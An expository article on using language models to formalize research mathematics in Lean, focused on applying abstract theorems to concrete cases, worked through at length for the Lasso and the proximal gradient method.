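# From general theorems to particular cases: formalizing research mathematics with language models

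## Proof assistants, language models and the step from a general theorem to a particular case

Formalizing mathematics means writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a computer language so that a program called a proof assistant can check every logical step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are among the best-known proof assistants. For decades people did this work slowly, by hand. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took some 20 work-years. In autoformalization, a program reads the written mathematics and produces statements, proofs or both in the proof assistant's language. Since 2022 that program has usually been a large language model, which is trained on a vast body of text to produce text and code.

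Much research mathematics applies a general theorem to a particular object. For example, a mathematician may have a theorem that an algorithm converges for every function with certain properties, and want the same conclusion for one specific function. A theorem about every object that satisfies a list of conditions is an abstract theorem, and the specific function is a concrete case (many papers write "concrete instance"). Condition checking is the work of proving that the concrete case meets every assumption of the theorem. On paper, an author may spend one sentence on this or none, but a proof assistant requires a full proof. In 2025, language models that solved olympiad problems in Lean still had trouble with condition checking. By late 2026, language models were formalizing whole papers.

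### What a proof assistant checks

Here is a small theorem in Lean, complete with its proof:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  exact hm.add hn
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two integers m and n (ℤ stands for the integers), and assumes that m is even (`hm`) and that n is even (`hn`). The second line states the conclusion, that m + n is even. The proof comes after `by` and applies an existing lemma about sums of even numbers to these assumptions. To apply the theorem to 4 and 6, a user must supply proofs that 4 is even and that 6 is even. Lean checks these conditions, and it rejects an attempt to apply the theorem to 4 and 7 because 7 is not even.

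Lean's tools for finding and abbreviating proofs do not need to be trustworthy, because a small component called the kernel checks each logical step of every finished proof. The kernel can itself have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such errors. Lean's developers have responded with additional independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Breitner has built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness.

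Unfinished proofs are a more common problem. If the last line of the example read `sorry`, Lean would still compile the file, with a warning. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and it lets people outline an argument first and fill the gaps later. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the editor puts check marks beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on ends in `sorry`. The reference's remedy is the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including such gaps.

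A formal statement is faithful if it means exactly what the written source means. Lean's kernel cannot check this because it has no access to the source. A two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean compiles the definition, but the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone will notice this mistake sooner or later, since no proof of the statement will compile. A mistake that left the statement true would be harder to catch. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, therefore advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if they never write it.

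### Mathlib, type classes and the integers

Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, can cite it from there. Taylor (2026) estimates in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. To formalize a result beyond that coverage, a user first has to write the definitions and lemmas that the result needs and the library lacks.

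Mathlib states most of its abstract theorems with type classes. A type class is a named bundle of data and properties that a theorem can require. The standard example is the group: a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third, a neutral element that leaves every element unchanged, and an inverse for each element. A theorem about all groups starts with a phrase like `[Group G]`. According to course notes from Imperial College London, the square brackets make Lean look up the group structure on G automatically, so that nobody has to name it.

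The lookup works only if someone has already recorded the structure. An instance declaration does this by registering a particular object as a member of a type class and supplying the proofs. (Isabelle and Rocq have their own ways to do this.) LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Int.Defs* reproduces the declaration for the integers, which has thirteen entries. Five are properties a textbook reader would expect: addition is commutative and associative, adding zero on the left or the right changes nothing, and a number plus its negative is zero. Most of the other eight define what it means to add a number to itself n times and prove that this agrees with ordinary multiplication. Textbook definitions of a group don't include these entries, but Mathlib's design requires them.

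In Mathlib, the class `Group` is for operations in multiplicative notation, and the integers under multiplication are not a group, since 2 has no inverse among them. The integers instead have an instance of `AddCommGroup`, the class for commutative groups in additive notation. Brown CS 1951x's teaching file *LoVe13 BasicMathematicalStructures Demo* explains that Mathlib keeps parallel multiplicative and additive versions of such classes. So formalizing "the integers are a group", which is obvious to any mathematician, requires choosing a class and then supplying thirteen entries. Mathlib's contributors did this long ago for the integers, but nobody has done it for an object that a researcher invented last month.

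Type classes express only some of a theorem's assumptions. Others appear as ordinary hypotheses, like `hm` and `hn` above, and the user must usually prove each one by hand. A theorem in analysis may well have both kinds.

### Three tasks for a language model

"Formalizing mathematics with AI" covers three tasks that differ a good deal in difficulty and in how one can judge success.

In proof search, the machine is given a formal statement and has to find a proof that the kernel accepts. A prover is a language model, or a system built on one, that does this. Success is easy to score because the kernel checks each proof. Provers usually get many tries at each problem, and researchers report pass@k, the share of problems that a prover solves at least once in k attempts.

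Statement translation turns a sentence in English or mathematical notation into a formal statement without a proof. Compilation is a weak test of the result, as the Fermat example showed. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *From Solvers to Research*, treat this as a problem of specification, in which a useful translation has to compile and also preserve the intended mathematics. They note that a translation can compile, and even have a proof, while changing what the source meant. A person or another program therefore has to compare the two texts.

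The largest task is to translate a whole development, with its definitions, lemmas, theorems and proofs. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) presents a benchmark for this task, in which a system receives a theory to formalize and an empty project built on Mathlib. The benchmark uses theories whose definitions are mostly missing from Mathlib, so the system cannot simply import them, but close enough to its existing material that the system does not have to build another large theory first. A poor definition early on can make a later lemma unprovable, or provable for the wrong reason. Systems for this task are nearly always agents, meaning language models that repeatedly edit files, run the proof assistant and use the errors to revise their work.

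To apply an abstract theorem to a concrete case, a machine has to write faithful definitions and a faithful statement, and then find proofs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SITA*, distinguish this task from ordinary autoformalization, which they say concentrates on translating written theorems into formal statements and often neglects definitions and concrete cases. In their setting, the abstract theory is already in Lean, and the machine has to define the particular object, connect it to the theory through instance declarations, prove the theorem's conditions and draw the conclusion. They note that checking the conditions is often simpler than proving the result directly, though some conditions are hard to establish, and that the check can fill whole sections of a theoretical paper.

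### Why contest problems suit proof search

A typical competition problem might ask for a proof that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is a multiple of 6 for every integer n. In Lean the statement takes one line and uses only integer arithmetic and divisibility, which Mathlib supplies. Nobody has to write new definitions, which could be wrong, and a person can check the statement at a glance. The remaining task is purely to search for a proof. A prover can generate thousands of attempts and the kernel rejects the bad ones, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Developers also use the kernel's results as the reward signal in training, so that each accepted proof makes the prover a little more likely to produce others like it. The problems can still be hard, usually because the proof needs an idea, and search is a reasonable way to look for one.

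Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoformBench* that well-known benchmarks such as miniF2F (school competitions), PutnamBench (a university competition) and ProofNet (undergraduate courses) mainly test systems on self-contained problems whose formal vocabulary is already in place. Formalizing advanced mathematics, by contrast, is cumulative, because one must find or construct the definitions and lemmas a theorem depends on before proving it.

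A research paper usually introduces objects that Mathlib does not contain, such as a new class of functions or a variant of a known algorithm. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TaoBench* that developers have trained and tested provers almost entirely on problems stated in Mathlib's own definitions, while exploratory research tends to need definitions made for the problem at hand. A prover is then given unfamiliar definitions even where the underlying mathematics is familiar.

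A research paper also relies on general theorems, since hardly anyone proves everything from scratch. Its key step may be to cite a theorem from 1985 and say that the new object satisfies the hypotheses, so the conclusion holds for that object. A contest solution might similarly cite a standard inequality, with conditions such as "x is positive" that take a line to verify. In research, the new object and the old theorem may come from different authors with different conventions, and someone has to connect them.

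### An average of coin tosses

The law of large numbers implies, for example, that if a coin lands heads with probability p, the proportion of heads in repeated tosses tends to p with probability one. To get this from the general theorem, let Xᵢ be 1 if toss i comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. The proportion of heads in the first n tosses is then the average of X₁, …, Xₙ.

One abstract theorem that does the work is in Mathlib's *The strong law of large numbers*. For real-valued random variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, it has three hypotheses to check:

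- X₀ is integrable, which means roughly that it has a finite expected value;
- any two different variables in the sequence are independent;
- every Xᵢ has the same distribution as X₀.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, the averages tend to the expected value of X₀.

Repeated coin tosses clearly satisfy all three conditions of the law of large numbers, but a formal proof takes longer. Eberl gives one in Isabelle in *The Laws of Large Numbers*, using a version of the law that he proved there. To represent the repeated tosses mathematically, he constructs the space of all infinite sequences of heads and tails, with a probability measure that makes the tosses independent, each with probability p of heads. He then defines the Xᵢ on that space. The application also takes twelve lemmas. He proves five general ones before these definitions, three about independence and two about the integrability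 and expected value of a function of a single toss. The other seven come after the definitions and concern this coin. Two establish measurability, which is needed for "the probability that Xᵢ equals 1" to have a meaning, and two work out the distributions of a toss and of Xᵢ. The last three show that X₀ has a finite expected value, that the Xᵢ are independent, and that each has expected value p.

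The final item is needed to interpret the theorem's conclusion, not to meet its assumptions. The law gives convergence to "the expected value", and somebody still has to compute that this is p. Similarly, the law is about a sum of zeros and ones, and the last few lines of Eberl's proof convert it into a count of heads. Applying the law therefore takes work both to meet its hypotheses and to turn its general conclusion into the desired statement. None of the twelve lemmas is deep, though Eberl's proof of the law itself rests on a more advanced result, Birkhoff's theorem from ergodic theory. The application needs only a trivial idea but a nontrivial amount of work, which is nearly the reverse of a contest problem.

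The example also shows how a small error in an abstract theorem can go unnoticed. Suppose a translator wrote a version for fair coins that required Xᵢ and Xⱼ to be independent for all i and j, forgetting to add that i and j must differ. A fair toss is not independent of itself, because it comes up heads with probability one half, and independence would require that probability to equal its own square, a quarter. No sequence of fair tosses could satisfy the hypotheses, so the theorem would be vacuously true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Anyone who tried to apply the theorem to an actual coin would get stuck at the independence condition. A successful application to even one concrete case proves that the hypotheses can hold together.

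### From 2022 to 2026

Autoformalization with language models dates from 2022, when Yuhuai Wu and colleagues presented "Autoformalization with Large Language Models" at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to Jiang and colleagues, early work translated written mathematics into Isabelle and used the translated statements to train provers.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. Human experts had first translated the problems into formal language. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems in the miniF2F benchmark.

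Research mathematics lagged, though by less time than many expected. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck. In November 2025 Li and colleagues wrote that language models still had difficulty formalizing theorems that come from applying abstract structures to concrete settings, and that nobody had systematically explored automating that step. By March 2026 Math Inc. had autoformalized the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions. Hales says the formalization was about 500,000 lines long, roughly as long as the handmade Kepler proof, and later pruning cut it to about 200,000. In September Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

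Taylor recalls that in February 2026 autoformalizing a paper was far from trivial and produced extremely poor code. Within a month, he and a collaborator had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen people in his research community had done the same with theirs. That month, Liehr and colleagues published a guide with a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib, though they warn that much of its advice will be out of date within months. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI remarkably good at proving theorems, formally and informally, but worry that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage.

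Any claim from 2025 that language models cannot do some part of this work should therefore be given with its date. Even a publication date can mislead, because the models tested may be older. Taylor and colleagues published in March 2026, but the general-purpose models they tested included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by November Arnal and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra. The failures in the older papers still help explain which parts of condition checking cause trouble and why, but the percentages describe only the models of that time.

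## What must be proved before a general theorem applies: a worked example

The Lasso is a statistical method for fitting a linear model while setting many of its coefficients to exactly zero. For a matrix A, a vector b and a number μ > 0, it chooses the vector x that minimizes

F(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² + μ‖x‖₁.

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data, and the second penalizes large coefficients. The minimizer generally has no formula, so programs approach it in steps, and a user wants to know how close they get after k steps.

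A general theorem answers this question for a whole family of problems. Applying one to the Lasso requires choosing the theorem, defining the Lasso in Lean, matching those definitions to the theorem's, and checking the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues use the same example to explain SITA, their system for automating such applications. The Lean code below follows the outline in their appendix, with shorter names.

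### Choosing the theorem

optsuite's *optlib*, a Lean library of optimization theory maintained mainly at Peking University, contains convergence theorems for several algorithms, but not all of them apply to the Lasso. Gradient descent moves repeatedly against the gradient (the vector of partial derivatives), and its theorem covers only differentiable functions. F has a corner wherever an entry of x is zero. The subgradient method allows corners, but its theorem assumes a limit on how steep the function can get anywhere, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) state it in *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*. The term ½‖Ax − b‖² has no such limit because it grows quadratically.

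The proximal gradient method does fit, and so do two accelerated variants in the same library. The basic method minimizes a sum f + h, where f is differentiable and h may have corners. For the Lasso, f(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² and h(x) = μ‖x‖₁. From the current point xₖ, the method first takes a gradient step on f alone, z = xₖ − t∇f(xₖ), where t is the step size. The next point xₖ₊₁ is the u that minimizes t·h(u) + ½‖u − z‖². This proximal step reduces h without moving far from z.

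The theorem has these assumptions:

- f and h are convex, which for f means that f(αx + βy) ≤ αf(x) + βf(y) whenever α and β are nonnegative and add up to 1;
- f is differentiable, and its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y;
- L is positive;
- t is positive and at most 1/L.

The conclusion is that F(xₖ) − F(y) ≤ ‖x₀ − y‖²/(2kt) for every k ≥ 1 and every point y. The usual choice of y is the minimizer x⋆.

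A short proof shows where the assumptions enter. Suppose that one step leads from x to p, and let y be any point. Convexity of f bounds f(y) from below by the tangent to f at x. Convexity of h bounds h(y) from below in the same way, with a slope at p that the proximal step supplies. The Lipschitz condition and t ≤ 1/L bound f(p) from above by f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), p − x⟩ + ‖p − x‖²/(2t), where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Adding the three inequalities gives

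F(p) − F(y) ≤ (‖x − y‖² − ‖p − y‖²)/(2t).

Setting y = x shows that F never increases from one step to the next. We then sum the inequality over the first k steps. On the right, neighbouring terms cancel and leave at most ‖x₀ − y‖²/(2t). On the left, the sum is at least k(F(xₖ) − F(y)), because F was no lower at any earlier step. Dividing by k finishes the proof.

This argument does not require y to be a minimizer. Li and colleagues noticed the same thing about gradient descent while formalizing it in 2024. Their proximal gradient theorem of that year still assumed that y is a minimizer and that h is continuous. The version in *SITA* drops both assumptions, so anyone applying it has two fewer conditions to check. It is restricted to finite-dimensional spaces, where a real-valued convex function is automatically continuous.

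### One step by hand

Take A = diag(1, 2), b = (3, 2) and μ = 1. For a point (u, v),

F(u, v) = ½(u − 3)² + ½(2v − 2)² + |u| + |v|,

and the gradient of the smooth part is (u − 3, 4v − 4). If two points differ by (p, q), their gradients differ by (p, 4q), which is at most four times as long, and exactly four times as long when p = 0. So L = 4, and the largest step size the theorem allows is t = 1/4.

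The gradient at the starting point (0, 0) is (−3, −4), so the gradient step leads to (0.75, 1). For these numbers the proximal step subtracts tμ = 0.25 from each entry, as the next part of the work will show, and the new point is (0.5, 0.75). The value of F falls from 6.5 to 4.5. The minimizer is (2, 0.75), where the derivatives u − 3 + 1 and 4v − 4 + 1 both vanish and F equals 3.375. The remaining gap is therefore 1.125, while the theorem guarantees only that it is at most (2² + 0.75²)/(2 · ¼) = 9.125.

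The bound is loose in this example. The gap after k steps is exactly 2 · (9/16)ᵏ, which is about 0.006 after ten steps, while the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 0.91. But the theorem does need its conditions. With t = 1, four times the permitted size, the first step leads to (2, 3), where the gap is 10.125, above the 2.28 that the formula would give as an upper bound. In later steps the second entry becomes −4, then 15, and its size grows without limit.

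### Defining the Lasso

This is the abstract side in Lean, with dots in place of proofs:

```lean
class Problem (f h : E → ℝ)

class ProxGrad (p : Problem f h) (start : E) where
  t : ℝ
  x : ℕ → E
  start_eq : x 0 = start
  step_eq : ∀ k, prox_prop (t • h) (x k - t • gradient f (x k)) (x (k + 1))

theorem ProxGrad.bound (alg : ProxGrad p start) (y : E) (L : NNReal)
    (f_convex : ConvexOn ℝ univ f) (h_convex : ConvexOn ℝ univ h)
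    (f_diff : Differentiable ℝ f) (f_lip : LipschitzWith L (gradient f))
    (L_pos : (0 : ℝ) < L) (t_pos : 0 < alg.t) (t_le : alg.t ≤ 1 / L) (k : ℕ+) :
    (f + h) (alg.x k) - (f + h) y ≤ 1 / (2 * k * alg.t) * ‖start - y‖ ^ 2 := ...
```

`E` is any finite-dimensional space with an inner product. `ProxGrad` bundles a step size, a sequence of points, and the two facts that make the sequence a run of the algorithm. `prox_prop g z u` means that u minimizes g(w) + ½‖w − z‖² over all w. Li and colleagues defined it as a property of u rather than a function that returns u because, for some g, that sum has no minimizer or more than one.

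The concrete side begins with the Lasso itself:

```lean
abbrev V (n : ℕ) := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n)

class Lasso (A : Matrix (Fin m) (Fin n) ℝ) (b : Fin m → ℝ) (μ : ℝ) where
  A_ne : A ≠ 0
  μ_pos : 0 < μ

def Lasso.f (_ : Lasso A b μ) : V n → ℝ := fun x ↦ 1 / 2 * ‖A *ᵥ x - b‖₂ ^ 2
def Lasso.h (_ : Lasso A b μ) : V n → ℝ := fun x ↦ μ * ‖x‖₁
def Lasso.L (_ : Lasso A b μ) : NNReal := |||Aᵀ * A|||

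class SoftThreshold (p : Lasso A b μ) (start : V n) where
  t : ℝ
  t_pos : 0 < t
  x : ℕ → V n
  z : ℕ → V n
  start_eq : x 0 = start
  z_eq : ∀ k, let d : V n := Aᵀ *ᵥ (A *ᵥ x k - b); z k = x k - t • d
  x_eq : ∀ k i, x (k + 1) i = Real.sign (z k i) * max (|z k i| - t * μ) 0
```

`V n` is n-dimensional Euclidean space, `*ᵥ` multiplies a matrix by a vector, and `Aᵀ` is the transpose of A. The triple bars stand for the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The last two fields state the algorithm as a programmer would write it, with explicit formulas for the gradient and for each entry. The entry formula, called soft-thresholding, moves each entry of z toward zero by tμ and stops at zero.

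This code contains no proofs, so Lean checks only that the types fit. Some mistakes would show up in later proofs. If the author forgot the factor ½ in `Lasso.f`, the gradient in `z_eq` would be half the true one, and nobody could prove that the two descriptions of the algorithm agree. But if the author forgot b in both places, the later proofs would all still work, even though they would be about a problem whose solution is always x = 0.

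The fields of `SoftThreshold` also assume that a suitable sequence exists. Here recursion produces one from any starting point and any positive t, so the class is not empty. For a more complicated algorithm, someone should prove this, because a theorem about an empty class is vacuous.

### Matching the definitions

Two instance declarations connect the Lasso to the abstract theory:

```lean
instance Lasso.toProblem (p : Lasso A b μ) : Problem p.f p.h where

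instance SoftThreshold.toProxGrad (alg : SoftThreshold p start) :
    ProxGrad p.toProblem start where
  t := alg.t
  x := alg.x
  start_eq := alg.start_eq
  step_eq := ...
```

The first declaration only records, in its type, that the Lasso has the form f + h. In the second, three lines each copy a field from one class to the other. The last line, `step_eq`, requires a proof that the explicit update equals the abstract one, and that proof has two parts.

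One part is the formula for the gradient. Expanding the square gives

f(x + d) = f(x) + ⟨Aᵀ(Ax − b), d⟩ + ½‖Ad‖².

The last term shrinks quadratically as d does, so f is differentiable and its gradient is Aᵀ(Ax − b).

The other part is that soft-thresholding solves the minimization in the proximal step. With s = tμ, that step minimizes s‖u‖₁ + ½‖u − z‖² over u. Both terms are sums over the entries, so we can minimize s|u| + ½(u − z)² for each entry separately, where u and z are now single numbers. For positive u the derivative is s + u − z, which is zero at u = z − s, and this is positive only if z > s. For negative u the candidate is z + s, which is negative only if z < −s. When |z| ≤ s, the only candidate left is u = 0, where |u| has a corner. Together, the three cases give the formula sign(z) · max(|z| − s, 0).

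That finds the candidate p but does not yet prove that it is a minimizer. For any other number u, the value at u minus the value at p equals

½(u − p)² + (p − z)(u − p) + s(|u| − |p|).

The first term is never negative, so it is enough to show that the sum of the other two is at least zero. If z > s, then p = z − s and their sum is s(|u| − u). If z < −s, their sum is s(|u| + u). If |z| ≤ s, then p = 0 and their sum is s|u| − zu. All three sums are nonnegative. In the numerical example, z = (0.75, 1) and s = 0.25, so p = (0.5, 0.75), as before.

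A paper would normally cite the soft-thresholding formula without proof. The appendix to *SITA* includes a Lean file for a signal-processing problem closely related to the Lasso, with a separate penalty for each coefficient. In that file, the line corresponding to `step_eq` relies on a lemma whose proof is `sorry`.

### Pitfalls that do not exist on paper

On paper, ℝⁿ is one object, but in Lean the plain type of n-tuples, `Fin n → ℝ`, and Euclidean space are different types with the same entries. According to Mathlib's documentation, the default norm of a plain tuple is the largest absolute value of its entries, so (3, 4) has norm 4, not the Euclidean norm 5.

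With A = diag(1, 2) and b = (3, 2) as before, the wrong norm would make the smooth part of the Lasso objective 4.5 at zero instead of 6.5, and the smooth part would no longer be differentiable everywhere. If the wrong norm appeared only in the final bound, the theorem could be false. Suppose b has ten entries, all equal to 3, A is the identity matrix, μ = 1 and t = ½. One step from zero leaves the objective 5 above its minimum, which is within the correct bound of 40 but exceeds the bound of 4 that the wrong norm gives.

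Plain tuples also lack an inner product, which the gradient depends on. Mathlib's general derivative is a linear map, which cannot be subtracted from a point, so Li and colleagues use the inner product to convert it into a vector. The skeleton therefore puts x in `EuclideanSpace`. Pairs of vectors have the same problem. In *Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) had to replace Lean's ordinary product of two spaces, whose norm is the larger of the two lengths, with a version that has the Euclidean norm.

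Mathlib's developers have tried to prevent this mistake. In the forum thread *Notation for vectors in euclidean space*, Wieser (2024) proposed a notation for Euclidean vectors to keep people from computing the wrong norm by accident. In *Writing a delaborator for WithLp.toLp*, Marion (2025) reported turning the type behind Euclidean space into a separate structure. Under the older design, the annotation `d : V n` in `z_eq` was enough to turn a tuple into a Euclidean vector. Authors now have to convert explicitly between the two with Mathlib's functions `toLp` and `ofLp`, so code that was correct in early 2025 may not compile today.

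Numbers in Lean also have types. Mathlib's Lipschitz condition takes a nonnegative real constant (`NNReal`), the step size is an ordinary real, and k is a positive whole number (`ℕ+`). The product 2 · k · t makes sense only after Lean converts k to a real number. The position of the conversion matters because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers. If Lean computed 1/(2k) before the conversion, the result would be 0, and the theorem would imply that every step reaches the minimum.

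Lean usually inserts the conversions correctly, but they can then obstruct a proof. A forum user, Strategist _ (2025), found in *Coercion of 1 : ℕ+ to 1 : ℝ≥0∞* that Lean rejected a function space with exponent 1 because the 1 had started as a positive whole number. Similarly, one of Optlib's theorems is about linear maps, so applying it to a problem with a matrix requires a conversion that Li and colleagues describe as challenging even for human experts.

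The type `ℕ+` also excludes k = 0. A mathematician would read the bound there as infinite or meaningless, but Lean defines division by zero to be zero, so the theorem would imply that the starting point is a minimizer. This is false in the numerical example, where the function's value at the starting point is 3.125 above the minimum.

Default values of this kind can also make definitions wrong. Li and colleagues define a generalized gradient for functions with corners by requiring a certain lower limit to be at least zero. In Lean's real numbers, a lower limit that should be infinite is zero by default. The function f(x) = −√|x| has a lower limit of −∞ at 0, so every number would count as a generalized gradient there, when in fact none exists. Li and colleagues avoid this by computing the limit in the extended real numbers, which include ±∞.

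### Checking the conditions

What remains is a list of lemmas, one for each condition, and the final theorem:

```lean
lemma Lasso.f_convex (p : Lasso A b μ) : ConvexOn ℝ univ p.f := ...
lemma Lasso.h_convex (p : Lasso A b μ) : ConvexOn ℝ univ p.h := ...
lemma Lasso.f_diff (p : Lasso A b μ) : Differentiable ℝ p.f := ...
lemma Lasso.f_lip (p : Lasso A b μ) : LipschitzWith p.L (gradient p.f) := ...
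lemma Lasso.L_pos (p : Lasso A b μ) : (0 : ℝ) < p.L := ...
```

theorem lasso_bound (alg : SoftThreshold p start) (y : V n)
    (t_le : alg.t ≤ 1 / p.L) (k : ℕ+) :
    (p.f + p.h) (alg.x k) - (p.f + p.h) y
      ≤ 1 / (2 * k * alg.t) * ‖start - y‖ ^ 2 :=
  alg.toProxGrad.bound y p.L p.f_convex p.h_convex p.f_diff p.f_lip
    p.L_pos alg.t_pos t_le k
```

For the convexity of f, let α and β be nonnegative with sum 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

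αf(x) + βf(y) − f(αx + βy) = ½αβ‖A(x − y)‖²,

and the right-hand side is never negative. The convexity of h is the triangle inequality, |αxᵢ + βyᵢ| ≤ α|xᵢ| + β|yᵢ|, summed over the entries and multiplied by μ. The gradient formula has already settled differentiability.

The gradient formula also gives the Lipschitz bound, since ∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = AᵀA(x − y), whose length is at most the operator norm of AᵀA times ‖x − y‖. So L can be that norm, which equals the square of A's largest singular value. TU Berlin's *ISTA and FISTA* gives L in this second form. In the signal-processing file from the *SITA* appendix, only the last line of the proof of the Lipschitz bound states this inequality. The earlier lines restate Mathlib's definition in terms of norms, because it uses distances that may be infinite, then substitute the gradient formula and rearrange matrix products until b cancels.

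The assumption A ≠ 0 is needed to prove L > 0. If A is zero, then AᵀA and its norm L are zero. If A is not zero, some vector x has Ax ≠ 0. Then ⟨x, AᵀAx⟩ = ‖Ax‖² > 0, so AᵀA is not zero and L is positive. A reader of the paper version may never think about the case A = 0, which is mathematically harmless because the gradient is zero everywhere, any positive number is a Lipschitz constant, and the theorem holds for every step size. The restriction comes from defining L as exactly the norm of AᵀA. The signal-processing file instead adds L > 0 to the assumptions in its algorithm class, which avoids a proof there but requires whoever uses the class to prove the condition.

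The bound t ≤ 1/L remains an assumption of the final theorem, as it should, because the user chooses t. The proof of the theorem merely applies the abstract one to the lemmas. Most of the mathematics is in a few of the lines:

| Lean line | Usual wording on paper | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| `toProblem` | "the Lasso has the form f + h" | nothing |
| `t`, `x`, `start_eq` | none | copying a field |
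| `step_eq` | "the proximal step is soft-thresholding" | the gradient formula and three cases |
| `f_convex` | "f is clearly convex" | one identity |
| `h_convex` | "so is h" | the triangle inequality |
| `f_diff` | usually none | the gradient formula |
| `f_lip` | "∇f is Lipschitz" | a bound on a matrix norm |
| `L_pos` | usually none | A ≠ 0 |
| `lasso_bound` | "hence" | applying the theorem |

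Lean checks some further conditions automatically, without needing a line in the file. The abstract theorem assumes that `E` has a norm, an inner product and finite dimension. These assumptions are stated as type classes, and Mathlib already has the instances for Euclidean space.

### A condition that is hard to check

The lemmas above have the same short proofs for every A, b and μ. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) property, which many convergence theorems for nonconvex functions assume, is much harder to establish. Li and colleagues use it in Lean to prove convergence of a method that updates two blocks of variables in turn. The iterates converge to a critical point, where zero is a generalized gradient of the objective, if the objective is bounded below and has the KL property, its smooth part has a Lipschitz gradient, the step sizes are suitable and the iterates stay bounded.

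The definition concerns the slope of a function f near a point a. Write ∂f(x) for the set of generalized gradients at x, and slope(x) for the length of the shortest of them. Then f has the KL property at a if there are a neighbourhood of a, a number η > 0 and a function φ on [0, η) such that

φ′(f(x) − f(a)) · slope(x) ≥ 1

for every x in the neighbourhood with f(a) < f(x) < f(a) + η. The function φ must be continuous and concave with φ(0) = 0, and its derivative must be continuous and positive on (0, η). The slope may shrink as x approaches a, but only at a rate that φ can compensate for. For f(x) = x² at 0, φ(s) = √s works, and the product is exactly 1. For f(x) = x³ sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0, nothing works, because the function has local maxima with positive values arbitrarily close to 0 and the slope at each of them is zero.

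Li and colleagues also proved in Lean that a lower semicontinuous function, one that never jumps upward in a limit, has the property at every noncritical point. Critical points are harder because someone has to supply φ. For the Lasso with A = diag(1, 2), finding φ is easy. Near the minimizer, F(2 + p, 0.75 + q) exceeds the minimum by ½p² + 2q², and the gradient is (p, 4q). Its squared length, p² + 16q², is at least twice that excess, so φ(s) = √(2s) works. But this argument uses the location of the minimizer and the signs of its entries, and there is no formula for either when A is a general matrix. A nonconvex function may also have many critical points.

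Mathematicians avoid searching for φ by citing a theorem about semialgebraic functions. A set is semialgebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it, and a function is semialgebraic if its graph is. *Robust Sparse Phase Retrieval* (2025) cites the result that every semialgebraic function has the KL property, with φ(s) = c·s^(1−θ) for some c > 0 and some rational θ in [0, 1). *Strongly Convex Maximization via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm with the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz Inequality* (2025) notes that the property might be hard to check for a given function, then lists large families that the theorem covers, including polynomials, finite sums and products of semialgebraic functions, and ‖x‖₁.

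With this theorem, a proof on paper can be very short. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) considers the function that equals x²/(2τ) + τ/2 for τ > 0, equals 0 at x = τ = 0 and is infinite elsewhere. For τ > 0, the equation y = x²/(2τ) + τ/2 is equivalent to 2τy − x² − τ² = 0. The graph is therefore the set defined by this polynomial equation and the inequality τ > 0, together with a single point, so it is semialgebraic. A citation for lower semicontinuity completes the proof.

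A Lean version of these few lines needs a definition of semialgebraic functions and a proof that they have the KL property. To handle functions built from simpler ones, it also needs the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, by which dropping coordinates from a semialgebraic set leaves a semialgebraic set. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) gives the background. Compositions depend on this theorem because the graph of f(g(x)) is obtained by dropping y from the set of triples (x, y, w) with y = g(x) and w = f(y).

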